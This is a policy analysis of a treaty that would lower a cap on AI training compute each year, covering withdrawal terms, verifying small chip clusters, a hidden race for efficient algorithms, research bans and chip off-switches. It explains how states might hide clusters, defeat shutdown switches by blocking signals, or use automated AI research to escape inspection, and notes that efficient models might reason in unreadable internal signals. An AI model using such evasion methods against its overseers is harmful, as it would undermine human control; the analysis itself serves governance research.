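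None of the other withdrawals followed a scheduled cut. The ABM Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles, had fixed limits. The Baltic states, Finland and Poland had accepted a total ban on anti-personnel mines and changed their minds after Russia, which never joined the ban, invaded Ukraine. Under the Paris Agreement, a government that dislikes its next target can choose a weaker one. Japan left the naval treaties more because of status and domestic politics than because of a coming reduction.

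No member left the ozone treaty when the parties brought its deadlines forward, which is evidence against a wave of departures. But those cuts were cheap, and a costly AI cap would give states more reason to leave.

The withdrawals do show that a notice period can give an election time to reverse an exit before it has much effect. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement barred any notice of withdrawal for three years after it entered into force and then required another year. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election, and the country was out for only 107 days before his successor rejoined. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year bar had expired, and leaving took just a year.

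Notice gives less protection against a state that has already decided to leave. Sixteen days after leaving the INF Treaty, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty had banned, so it had clearly prepared during the notice period. North Korea gave notice to leave the NPT in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it took effect. Ten years later it announced that it would leave after a single day, on the grounds that it had already served the rest of the notice period. Many governments still reject that exit as invalid, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Helfer cites the general rule that a state may revoke a withdrawal before it takes effect. A compute agreement should therefore specify that a state that revokes its notice must serve the full period if it gives notice again.

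### Leaving without the chips

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the strictest exit terms of any of the proposals. It would let a state leave with 12 months' notice, but only after the state proved that it could no longer build or run dangerous AI. During those months the state would have to send its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places the Executive Council approved, or permanently disable them. Afterwards the remaining members could still sabotage or attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties.

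On these terms, a state that left lawfully would be worse off than if it had stayed. Members can keep using existing models in supervised data centres, while a state that left would lose the data centres as well. The United States would have to give up almost all of its AI computing capacity to escape a limit on training. No government would do this to avoid a cut, so lawful exits ahead of a cut should disappear.

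A great power that wanted to leave would ignore the terms and keep its chips, because it would face possible attack either way and could respond much better with them. The draft's assurance that cooperation will help leavers avoid an attack might persuade a small country, but is much less likely to persuade one with nuclear weapons. Members would also promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation or retaliate against it, but a state that had left would no longer be bound by that promise. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that barriers to exit are hard to build, and cite North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

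Either founder, the United States or China, could also easily obstruct the procedure. The Council must approve where a leaver's chips go, and the withdrawal article does not suspend the leaver's veto on the Council, so either country could reject every destination proposed for its own hardware. Either could also avoid the withdrawal article altogether by accusing the other of cheating, since international law lets a state suspend or abandon a treaty after another party's serious violation. The draft would therefore give a state that wanted to leave a strong reason to make such an accusation, true or not.

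A government that feared superintelligence as much as MIRI does might still sign, because the terms would make it hard for its rival to leave too. A less worried government would probably object that the terms left it no safe response if the agreement failed. American senators would ask why the country must destroy its chips before it could leave a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest making the terms enforceable by moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it, or by letting each power remotely disable the other's chips. Either arrangement would have to be in place before anyone wanted to leave.

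### A fixed term

Finke's July 2026 paper puts more weight on sovereignty. He assumes that neither power can switch off the other's chips and that reputation is the main reason to comply. During the five-year term he proposes, a state could withdraw only after extraordinary events and with four months' notice.

Finke bases the notice period on an emergency in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts building a data centre. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead of that country, so he sets the notice period to match the fastest construction time so far. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause entirely. He points to the relative success of the Washington naval treaty, which nobody could leave before the end of 1936, and to the disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

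The paper's main concern is how such an agreement should end. None of the arms and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed says what would count as success and so allow the parties to lift the limits. He compares several conditions for raising a compute cap by asking whether each tracks the real danger, whether the parties can check it, how much sovereignty it preserves and whether it has a precedent:

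- **A period without AI accidents.** This is fairly easy to check, but existing models might behave well while more powerful ones would not. Somebody who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident.
- **A single international AI project.** This would reduce the pressure to race, but any state whose participation was essential could keep the limits in force by refusing to join.
- **Progress in safety research and preparation.** This tracks the danger best. Experts might have to agree that the risk had fallen, or developers might have to build a capable model that testers could not induce to produce harmful output. But governments may disagree with the experts, and no current test settles the question.

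Since no condition is good enough yet, he would impose the cap at once and settle the conditions during the five years. A state would have less reason to leave if it saw a realistic, lawful way to loosen the cap.

A fixed term could also make early exit less attractive. If a five-year agreement required a year's notice, a state that gave notice at the end of the third year would be free of the cap only one year earlier than if it had waited for the agreement to expire. But a falling cap makes expiry more dangerous. If a cap of 10^24 halved each year, it would be about 3 × 10^22 after five years, and the next day there might be no limit at all. Every company would have reason to keep its chips and prepare a large run for that date.

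The weak point in Finke's exit clause is the word "extraordinary". If the departing state decides what counts as extraordinary, as it does under the usual wording, a government that disliked the next cut could leave in four months. The parties could instead list the permitted grounds, such as an outsider's training run above the cap, and have a panel confirm them. They would have to explicitly exclude the scheduled cuts. A state could still defy the panel, but it would then be openly breaking the agreement, and its rival could respond without waiting out a notice period.

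## How much verification would each reduction need?

Each reduction would need more verification than the last, because it takes fewer chips to break a lower cap. By the figures in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s perform about 10^22 operations in a week, so reaching the opening cap of 10^24 FLOP in a week takes about 1,600 chips. If the cap falls by two-thirds each year, it will be 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP after three years. About 60 chips could then reach it in a week, so inspectors would have to look for a couple of server cabinets instead of rooms full of chips.

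### Finding smaller clusters

Scher and colleagues expect governments to find a site with 100,000 chips easily, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that searches work down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but much less well below that. They cite estimates that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide use more power than a 10,000-chip site, while 10,000 to 30,000 use more than a 100-chip site. They base the 10,000-chip threshold on a single study of public satellite images, and intelligence agencies may do better.

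Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding undeclared ones. The first two get more expensive as the cap falls but remain possible, because inspectors already know where to look. The search for undeclared chips fails first. If factories send every new chip to a monitored site, the remaining worry is the chips sold before the agreement. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace many of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. If those were all H100s, they could carry out about 600 week-long training runs at once, each as large as the opening cap allows, or about 17,000 at the cap three years later.

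### Which methods are ready?

Under the MIRI draft, each state would first register the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. At the declared sites, inspectors, cameras, and meters for power and network traffic would monitor how owners use the chips, and the technical body could rerun some declared jobs to see whether the results match. To look for undeclared sites, governments would rely on sales records, satellites, interviews and whistleblowers. They could also request a challenge inspection, which gives inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours.

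The draft's main text allows 120 days to bring every covered cluster into a declared site, but an appendix allows two years for the smallest. On the appendix's expected timeline, governments would register clusters above 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. If efficiency triples each year, then after two years 16 chips can do the work that took 144 at signing.

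*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 verification and enforcement methods by how close they are to use. The table shows some of the ratings.

| Readiness | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Physical inspection, cloud companies' billing records, rough monitoring of power use |
| Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research | Chip registers, software that checks a chip's location |
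| Needs research and development | Meters on the chip that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

The verification methods that a treaty between rivals most needs are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A cap that held capability constant would have to fall at least 400-fold in that time. Scher and colleagues hope that fitting devices to existing chips would cut the four-year rollout to one or two years.

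A method that works within one country may also fail between rivals. Software has recognised AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy, but that was in cloud data centres whose operators cooperated. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who wants to mislead it.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise find that the vast majority of methods need years of research. But they argue that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. They also think governments could soon impose the limits on connections between chips that the MIRI draft allows. Ansari is more doubtful about such limits, because new training methods may need less communication between chips.

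So an agreement signed soon would depend mainly on people inside the other side's buildings, which rivals have usually found hard to accept.

### What inspections give away

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit their arms, although military spending takes about 2.2% of world output and a deal could leave everybody better off. They argue that monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Fear of cheating alone does not fully explain why deals are rare, since a state could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere.

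They express the first condition as an inequality. Leaving out the discount on future gains, a state keeps its promise if

(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the state loses if the deal ends, G is its gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. Success also exposes the cheater, which is why λ appears on the left. With invented values of S = 1, G = 5 and k = 0.1, and a period of one year, the rival needs these chances of detection:

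| Chance that a secret effort succeeds in a year | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 15% | 59% |
| 20% | 88% |

Better algorithms would move a state down this table, because a secret project would need fewer chips and could finish sooner. The project would also be harder to find. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because cheating on a ban shifts the balance of power more. They also expect inspections to be more intrusive when the restricted item is small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods. AI chips are already civilian goods, and the relevant clusters would get smaller every year.

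The second condition explains some failures that look like bad faith. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein feared for his life. The inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the security office that protected him, while the United States was helping his opponents and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

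Between the world wars, the naval powers could limit battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, partly because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors, fearing they would discover what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

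Coe and Vaynman study Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War, which together cover almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how widespread the problem was, but not how many deals it prevented, since governments also had other reasons to refuse. The cases suggest that, as the cap fell, compute would move from the kind of thing that rivals managed to limit towards the kind that they did not. A data centre with 100,000 chips resembles a battleship, because a rival can see it from outside, while a cluster of 60 chips is more like an interwar aircraft factory.

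### Inspectors in the data centre

An American data centre may hold unreleased models, customers' private data and work for the armed forces. Under the MIRI draft, a developer seeking approval for a supervised run must show the technical body all of its training code and data. A Chinese inspector who watched enough of these runs might learn methods that China lacks. Inspectors would also learn where the chips are and how power reaches them. This could help a rival attack the data centre, which the draft permits as a last resort. The draft reduces foreign inspectors' access to sensitive sites, which are the ones a rival would most want to see.

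The two powers would fear different losses from inspections. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to harm a closed state more, since outsiders know less about it already, while the leader in AI has more valuable methods to lose. Inspections would also be more dangerous for a state with few chips. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that monitoring is harder to reconcile with security when forces are relatively small, as in South Asia or the Middle East. China has about a tenth of America's compute, so each site it disclosed would probably hold a larger share of its total.

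Careful design can sometimes solve the problem. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The INF Treaty of 1987 used narrower inspections. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector that did not reveal the SS-25's design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses this example to point out that AI has no comparable physical measurement. The nearest equivalent would be a sealed meter that reports only whether a chip has taken part in a run above the cap, and Ansari puts such a meter years away.

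A neutral inspector who reported only whether a state was complying would also help. The MIRI draft's technical body could have done this, but the draft requires it to pass everything it learns to Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues think each power will insist on doing its own analysis. They are probably right, but sharing everything gives up the main advantage of a neutral inspector.

### Cut first or verify first?

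Negotiators could set fixed dates for the cuts, make each cut wait until inspectors pass a test, or delay the cap itself until verification works.

START I set fixed dates for lowering its ceilings, and no reduction had to wait until everyone was satisfied with the inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their weapons, and inspectors checked the declared numbers within six months of the treaty taking effect in 1994. The two sides carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years and shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. This worked partly because a missile stays the same size when the limit falls, so inspectors could check a ceiling of 6,000 warheads with the methods they had used at 9,150. A lower compute cap means inspectors have to find smaller groups of chips, and a method that finds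 1,600 chips may miss 60.

In the MIRI draft's suggested stages, verification comes first and no cap would apply until the fourth stage. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips, exchanging confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and data centres, and warning each other of large training runs. They would then negotiate a ban and test ways of checking chip use. Scher and colleagues give no dates and call the sequence a hypothetical path, not a recommendation.

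If the first three stages took five years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would, when it began, allow models as capable as those that now take 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and companies could train without any limit in the meantime. Inspection would also get harder during those years, because there would be more chips to find and governments might have begun to build secret sites.

A test that inspectors must pass before each cut gets harder every year, although it seems a reasonable compromise. Suppose that inspectors can account for every cluster above 1,000 chips when the agreement is signed, and that better methods halve this threshold each year. A cut goes ahead only if inspectors can account for every cluster that could reach the new cap in a week of training.

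| Years after signing | Chips needed to reach the scheduled cap in a week | Smallest cluster inspectors can account for | What the actual cap buys, in FLOP at signing-year efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1,000 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 530 | 500 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 180 | 250 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 60 | 125 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 20 | 63 | 9 × 10^24 |

The first cut happens on time and the second a year late. By the fourth year the cap is two cuts behind schedule, although nobody has cheated or stalled and the inspectors have improved every year. The inspectors would have to get three times better each year to keep the cuts on time.

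With fixed dates, the cap would fall on schedule and permitted capability would stay at 10^24. But from the second year, each government would have to accept that its rival might own clusters large enough to break the cap but too small for inspectors to find. It could only guess whether the rival was complying. Such suspicion can lead to war even when the suspected state has complied, as it did with Iraq in 2003.

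The dilemma is less severe if small violations do not matter. The British Admiralty thought spies could miss a few extra tons on a battleship but not a large excess, and found this acceptable. Wagman similarly argues that because perfect verification is impossible for AI, cheating should be detectable and bring enough disadvantages that compliance makes sense.

Suppose that dangerous models need at least 10^26 FLOP at signing, a hundred times the cap. A secret project would then need 160,000 chips to train one in a week. Even if inspectors could never detect clusters smaller than 1,000 chips, threefold annual gains would take more than four years to shrink such a run enough to escape detection. The parties could not be sure how much of this margin they had, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. But they could use fixed dates for the early cuts, while the clusters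 that matter are large, and save the tests for later cuts.

### Who decides that inspectors have passed?

Any test gives a reluctant state another chance to delay. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body would choose how to check chips, and the United States or China could veto its choices and present the veto as a request for better cameras.

China or the United States could also block a challenge inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because such an inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council. The inspected state must approve the inspectors as well.

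A government that wants the agreement to survive has the opposite temptation, which is to say that inspectors passed a test they failed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on a rival's violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. An American president who had staked their reputation on the cap might accept weak inspections in China for the same reason.

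The parties could agree on a numerical pass mark before they sign. For example, a neutral team could set up 20 small clusters in each country without telling the inspectors where they were. If the inspectors found all 20, the parties could be 95% confident that inspectors would find at least 86% of similar clusters, slightly less than the 88% needed in the hardest case above. The result would apply only to clusters of that size, so the team would have to repeat the test before every cut. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so the test would leave none for real suspicions unless the parties exempted it.

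## Would a falling cap start a hidden race for more efficient algorithms?

A falling cap would make better algorithms more valuable to the companies and states it restricts, and give them a reason to keep those algorithms secret. It could also slow the search for better algorithms, because researchers need compute to find and test them. But the evidence so far suggests that a cap on the size of training runs would not affect most of that search, at least in the cap's first years.

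### Why a secret method would be worth more

Without a cap, if a rival finds a method that needs only a third of the compute, a company can match the rival's model by buying more chips and using three times as much compute. Once both have reached a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the company can no longer catch up this way. The rival's next model is as good as one the company would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the rival keeps that lead until somebody else finds or steals the method.

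Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that rising efficiency lets more developers afford a given level of performance and gives each developer better performance for the same money. In their model, the largest spenders therefore tend to stay ahead, even as others reach what used to be the frontier. A per-run cap would stop the largest spenders from gaining a lead through one enormous training run, so they would have more reason to seek one through better methods.

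The cap would also discourage developers from publishing efficiency gains. If the parties lower the limit whenever they observe a gain, a developer who publishes a threefold improvement will soon face a cap two-thirds lower, which cancels the benefit. The developer could keep the full benefit by keeping the improvement secret.

Each cut then adds to the pressure to find more efficient algorithms. If the cap falls to a third of its level every year, a developer who finds nothing new must train a weaker model every year. Developers therefore search harder, efficiency rises faster, and the parties have to cut the cap faster, so a developer who finds nothing new loses even more capability each year.

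This loop would not necessarily run out of control. That depends on how strongly developers respond to cuts, which nobody has measured. As an invented example, suppose efficiency would double each year without the extra pressure, and each cut matches that year's efficiency gain. If the pressure multiplies each year's gain by the square root of the factor by which the cap was cut the year before, the yearly gain rises from 2 to 2.8 to 3.4 and levels off at 4. If the pressure multiplies it by the whole factor, the gain goes from 2 to 4 to 8 to 16, and no review process could keep up.

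A cap might only slightly increase companies' efforts to find more efficient algorithms, because they already search hard. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to Plan A, describes better algorithms as AI companies' main protection from competitors today. Governments could increase their efforts more, since a state that could no longer win by building data centres might start a secret research programme.

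### How fast do algorithms improve?

The usual figure of threefold a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models. They estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year. They also estimated the 7.2-fold gain from the transformer, which Scher and colleagues equate to about two years of normal progress. Another discovery of that size would immediately leave a schedule of smooth yearly cuts behind.

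Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains why such estimates are uncertain. One approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and measure how quickly that amount fell. Researchers often have only a handful of models to compare, and this approach has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold drop per year. The other approach fits an equation to compute, capability and time, so its results depend on the assumptions behind the equation. Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

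Both methods mostly miss improvements in post-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. Epoch AI's author guesses that total improvement, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. *The Price of Progress* (2025) starts from the falling price of running open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware, so it is only indirect evidence about training. The table also includes an estimate from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, who ran their own experiments.

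| Estimate | Yearly gain | Constant-capability cap one year after 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 10^23 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^22 |

The highest and lowest caps differ by a factor of almost 30 after one year. A state could easily hide a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency within that margin.

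### Do the gains depend on large training runs?

Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. They then compared transformers with an older design, the LSTM, at increasing scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run.

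Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023, they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, mostly from the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and the amount of data. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow progress in algorithms, partly because a method that works best at large scale may look ordinary in a small test.

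If so, the falling cap would itself slow the loop, though perhaps late. Gundlach and colleagues' figure for 2023 assumes training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls by two-thirds a year would take four years to reach that level. Until then, researchers could lawfully do runs large enough to reveal gains like the transformer's.

The extrapolation is also shaky. Epoch AI points out that it covers about five orders of magnitude, and that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data may explain more of the progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) finds far larger gains from better data than from better models in a small experiment, though it cautions that it would be naive to conclude that data explains most progress. A ban that covered new algorithms but not data would therefore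 leave a large gap. The MIRI draft avoids this by counting data selection and generation as training methods.

Scale-dependence also gives negotiators a new point of dispute, which is the baseline for measuring efficiency. If a series of ever larger models all use the same modern design, their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. A government that wanted slow cuts could insist on the transformer baseline, and its rival could defend the LSTM one.

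### How much compute does a discovery take?

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI lists 36 innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used to develop each. Researchers who never had more than eight H100s could still have developed about half of them. A quarter took almost no compute to develop, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation.

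The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest cluster the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored is sixteen H100s. By the draft's figures, that cluster could repeat all the experiments in about 40 minutes.

Newer algorithmic innovations need more compute to develop. Among those that used a significant amount, the requirement grew about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. The estimates also leave out failed experiments and most of the later work of testing a method at scale. But researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and choose ideas they could test that way, so past use probably overstates what they need. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

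He studied limits on a researcher's total compute or hardware, which are stricter than the per-run caps in most proposals. At peak speed, a company with 100,000 H100s could complete about 3,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP in a year. If a per-run cap ruled out one giant run, the company might well use those chips for experiments instead. The cap could therefore help it find methods that work at small scale sooner, while making it harder to find those that work only above the cap.

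### Chinese developers under export controls

The closest real test of a cap is the American export controls that have limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and came close to the frontier. Barnett lists 17 innovations for V3, five of which DeepSeek developed itself, though he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) uses V3 to argue that researchers could keep improving AI even if the world's compute suddenly stopped growing.

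DeepSeek's work is good evidence that a chip shortage does not stop progress, but weak evidence that it speeds progress up. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have invented with more chips, and smugglers have brought some restricted chips into China.

Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that export controls strengthen China's drive to acquire AI capability. With fewer foreign chips, Chinese companies depend more on computing that the state subsidises. One development zone in Beijing refunds 40% of computing costs on domestic chips and 30% on others. Companies then look for capability wherever they can get it, including by training on the outputs of American models. Sun expects this effect to break down if domestic chips become too weak to train competitive models, which has not happened yet. The argument concerns subsidies and copying more than research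 into efficiency, but the same pressure would also reward efficiency research.

A falling cap would give developers a reason to keep more efficient algorithms secret, because publishing them would bring the next cut closer. Export controls don't test this incentive, since DeepSeek published its methods in detail under them and lost no chips by doing so.

### If AI does the research

A training cap would leave existing models in use, and some of them can help with research. In a 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington examined the claim that leading companies are close to fully automating AI research and development. It found empirical support for rapid progress toward this, but much less understanding of how far automation would speed up improvements in AI.

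If each round of algorithmic improvement made the next one easier, progress could accelerate without any growth in hardware. Epoch AI reports that some estimates imply that this would happen and others that it would not. The cap might also limit automated researchers if the benefits of the best new methods appear only in large training runs.

Automated research would be more certain to weaken inspections. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A government could use such a model to do secret research without recruiting well-known scientists, whose disappearance from public work might reveal the project.

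### The cruiser race after 1922

The naval powers similarly shifted their rivalry to cruisers, whose numbers the Washington treaty did not limit. The treaty limited each cruiser only to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and Britain, Japan and the United States all began building up to those limits. Designers saved weight wherever they could to fit in more guns, armour and speed, which was the naval equivalent of algorithmic efficiency. Some ships also broke the rules, including Japan's *Myoko* class, which was roughly a tenth too heavy.

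After the London treaty limited heavy cruisers as well, Japan built the *Mogami* class, which counted as light cruisers because they carried 6.1-inch guns. Japan replaced these with 8-inch guns after the treaties lapsed.

Cruisers were still easier to limit than algorithms would be. They could not take the place of battleships, and every navy could count its rivals' ships, so the powers could extend the limits to cruisers once they agreed on numbers. A better algorithm replaces the compute a treaty takes away, and a rival may never find out about it.

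### Banning the research

The MIRI draft's research restrictions cover research into better ways of training general AI, training across scattered sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international research division would decide which projects to forbid and which only to monitor. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain unrestricted. The list of techniques approved for supervised runs would help with enforcement, since a new technique in the code would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

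Barring new methods from any training run large enough to need approval would reduce the reward law-abiding companies get for finding them, but increase the reward for a state that cheats. If everyone else made no progress, a secret programme that tripled its efficiency each year would be 27 times as efficient as the others after three years.

Scher and colleagues would try to catch such a programme by tracking where researchers work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations, in addition to using interviews and intelligence work. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of them critical. But they concede that a handful of people with ordinary hardware could escape notice. Barnett adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that a state which keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably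 keep them out of its classified laboratories too.

The ban would also take away scientists' freedom to pursue and publish their work. American law already treats some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. The government dropped its best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, in 1979.

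Paying researchers to do something else would be less contentious. From 1994, an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists. Even paying 5,000 AI researchers $1 million a year each would cost less than 1% of what the four largest American cloud companies spend on capital projects.

### Publishing the research

Plan A would make a company's secret worthless by publishing it. Researchers would work in monitored data centres, and their code and experiments would be public, but the trained models would stay inside. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would limit outgoing data to about a megabyte a second. At that speed, it would take 12 days to transfer a one-terabyte model, about the size of the largest open ones, but someone could send out a description of a new method almost immediately.

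If companies had to disclose their methods, the parties to a falling cap could respond to a new method before anyone used it in a large training run. Disclosure would also make rules easier to enforce. In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models for danger, argues that outsiders could see whether a company was following a rule, and that researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and motive to check. The writer also warns that companies would have to give up extremely valuable trade secrets, and that the United States would give up a large part of its lead over China.

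A covert project could read all the published research without publishing its own, which makes verification difficult. The transparency plan very roughly estimates that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak if research were public, 47% if researchers worked behind a security barrier but could go home, and 14% if they could neither leave nor communicate with anyone outside. Its main protection against leaks is to prevent dangerous methods from being developed at all, which brings back much of the difficulty of a research ban.

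Plan A also lets companies study methods that the participating governments then forbid them to use. In his article for Forethought, Davidson points out that these methods would accumulate, and that a state that broke the agreement could start using them all at once.

### Holding hardware still

Davidson would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let capability rise slowly through better software. This would allow the progress in algorithms that a falling cap is meant to cancel. It would also avoid building up a huge stock of hardware that could make a later race more dangerous. If the parties found software riskier, they could start building again, whereas governments would struggle to destroy data centres they had already built.

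The main drawback is that software gains may produce AI that is harder to control. A more efficient model might reason in internal signals that people can't read, whereas a very large one can reason in ordinary language. Davidson calls this "a big deal" and is unsure which route is safer.

Inspectors could check compliance with a construction ban fairly easily, since factories and large data centres are hard to hide. They would have much more trouble checking that software advanced only slowly, because they would need to know what every laboratory had discovered, including anything it kept secret.

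New software could also leak to covert projects. Davidson suggests tighter security, software that runs well only on approved hardware, and a preference for methods that work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues found far smaller gains in small runs than in large ones, which gives some support to that preference. Favoring such methods would protect against a small group with a few stolen chips, but much less against a government. A state that had hidden the 1,600 H100s needed to reach the opening cap in a week could benefit from every method in the Gundlach study.

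## Could mutual threats make promised reductions believable?

A state's promise to cut its training compute is easier to believe if breaking the promise would hurt that state. Several proposals try to arrange this by giving each power some control over the other's chips. Threats to use that control are better suited to stopping a state from openly rushing to build superintelligence than to punishing one that delays a single cut by a few months, because the punishment would be far out of proportion to the delay.

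### Ways to reach a rival's chips

Manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a coded message. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed such an "operating license", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Under Plan A, American chips would need "continue" messages from China, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. To punish an American breach, China would only have to stop sending messages.

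A chip with a shutdown switch runs until it receives an order to stop, so its owner might defeat the switch by blocking outside signals. That would not work on a chip that needs approval to run, because it stops when it is cut off. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes security blocks made from standard circuit parts, which existing factories could add to the next generation of chips. Scher and colleagues expect controls that can withstand a capable state to take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months.

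The cruder alternative is to build data centres where the rival can reach them. Plan A suggests Mongolia for American data centres and Canada for Chinese ones. If the deal collapsed, Chinese troops could seize the American sites, though the staff would presumably destroy the chips first. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, gives two reasons for this approach in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Politicians may suspect that a coded switch can be hacked, whereas a building within reach of the other side's army is harder to fake. Sites abroad would also mean China didn't have to fire missiles at data centres in northern Virginia, which could start a world war.

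The parties could also agree on sanctions in advance. The MIRI draft provides for them, but its Executive Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block any joint penalty against itself. Sanctions would be more believable if they took effect automatically unless the Council voted to stop them, as the UN sanctions on Iran did in 2025.

### What a broken promise would be worth

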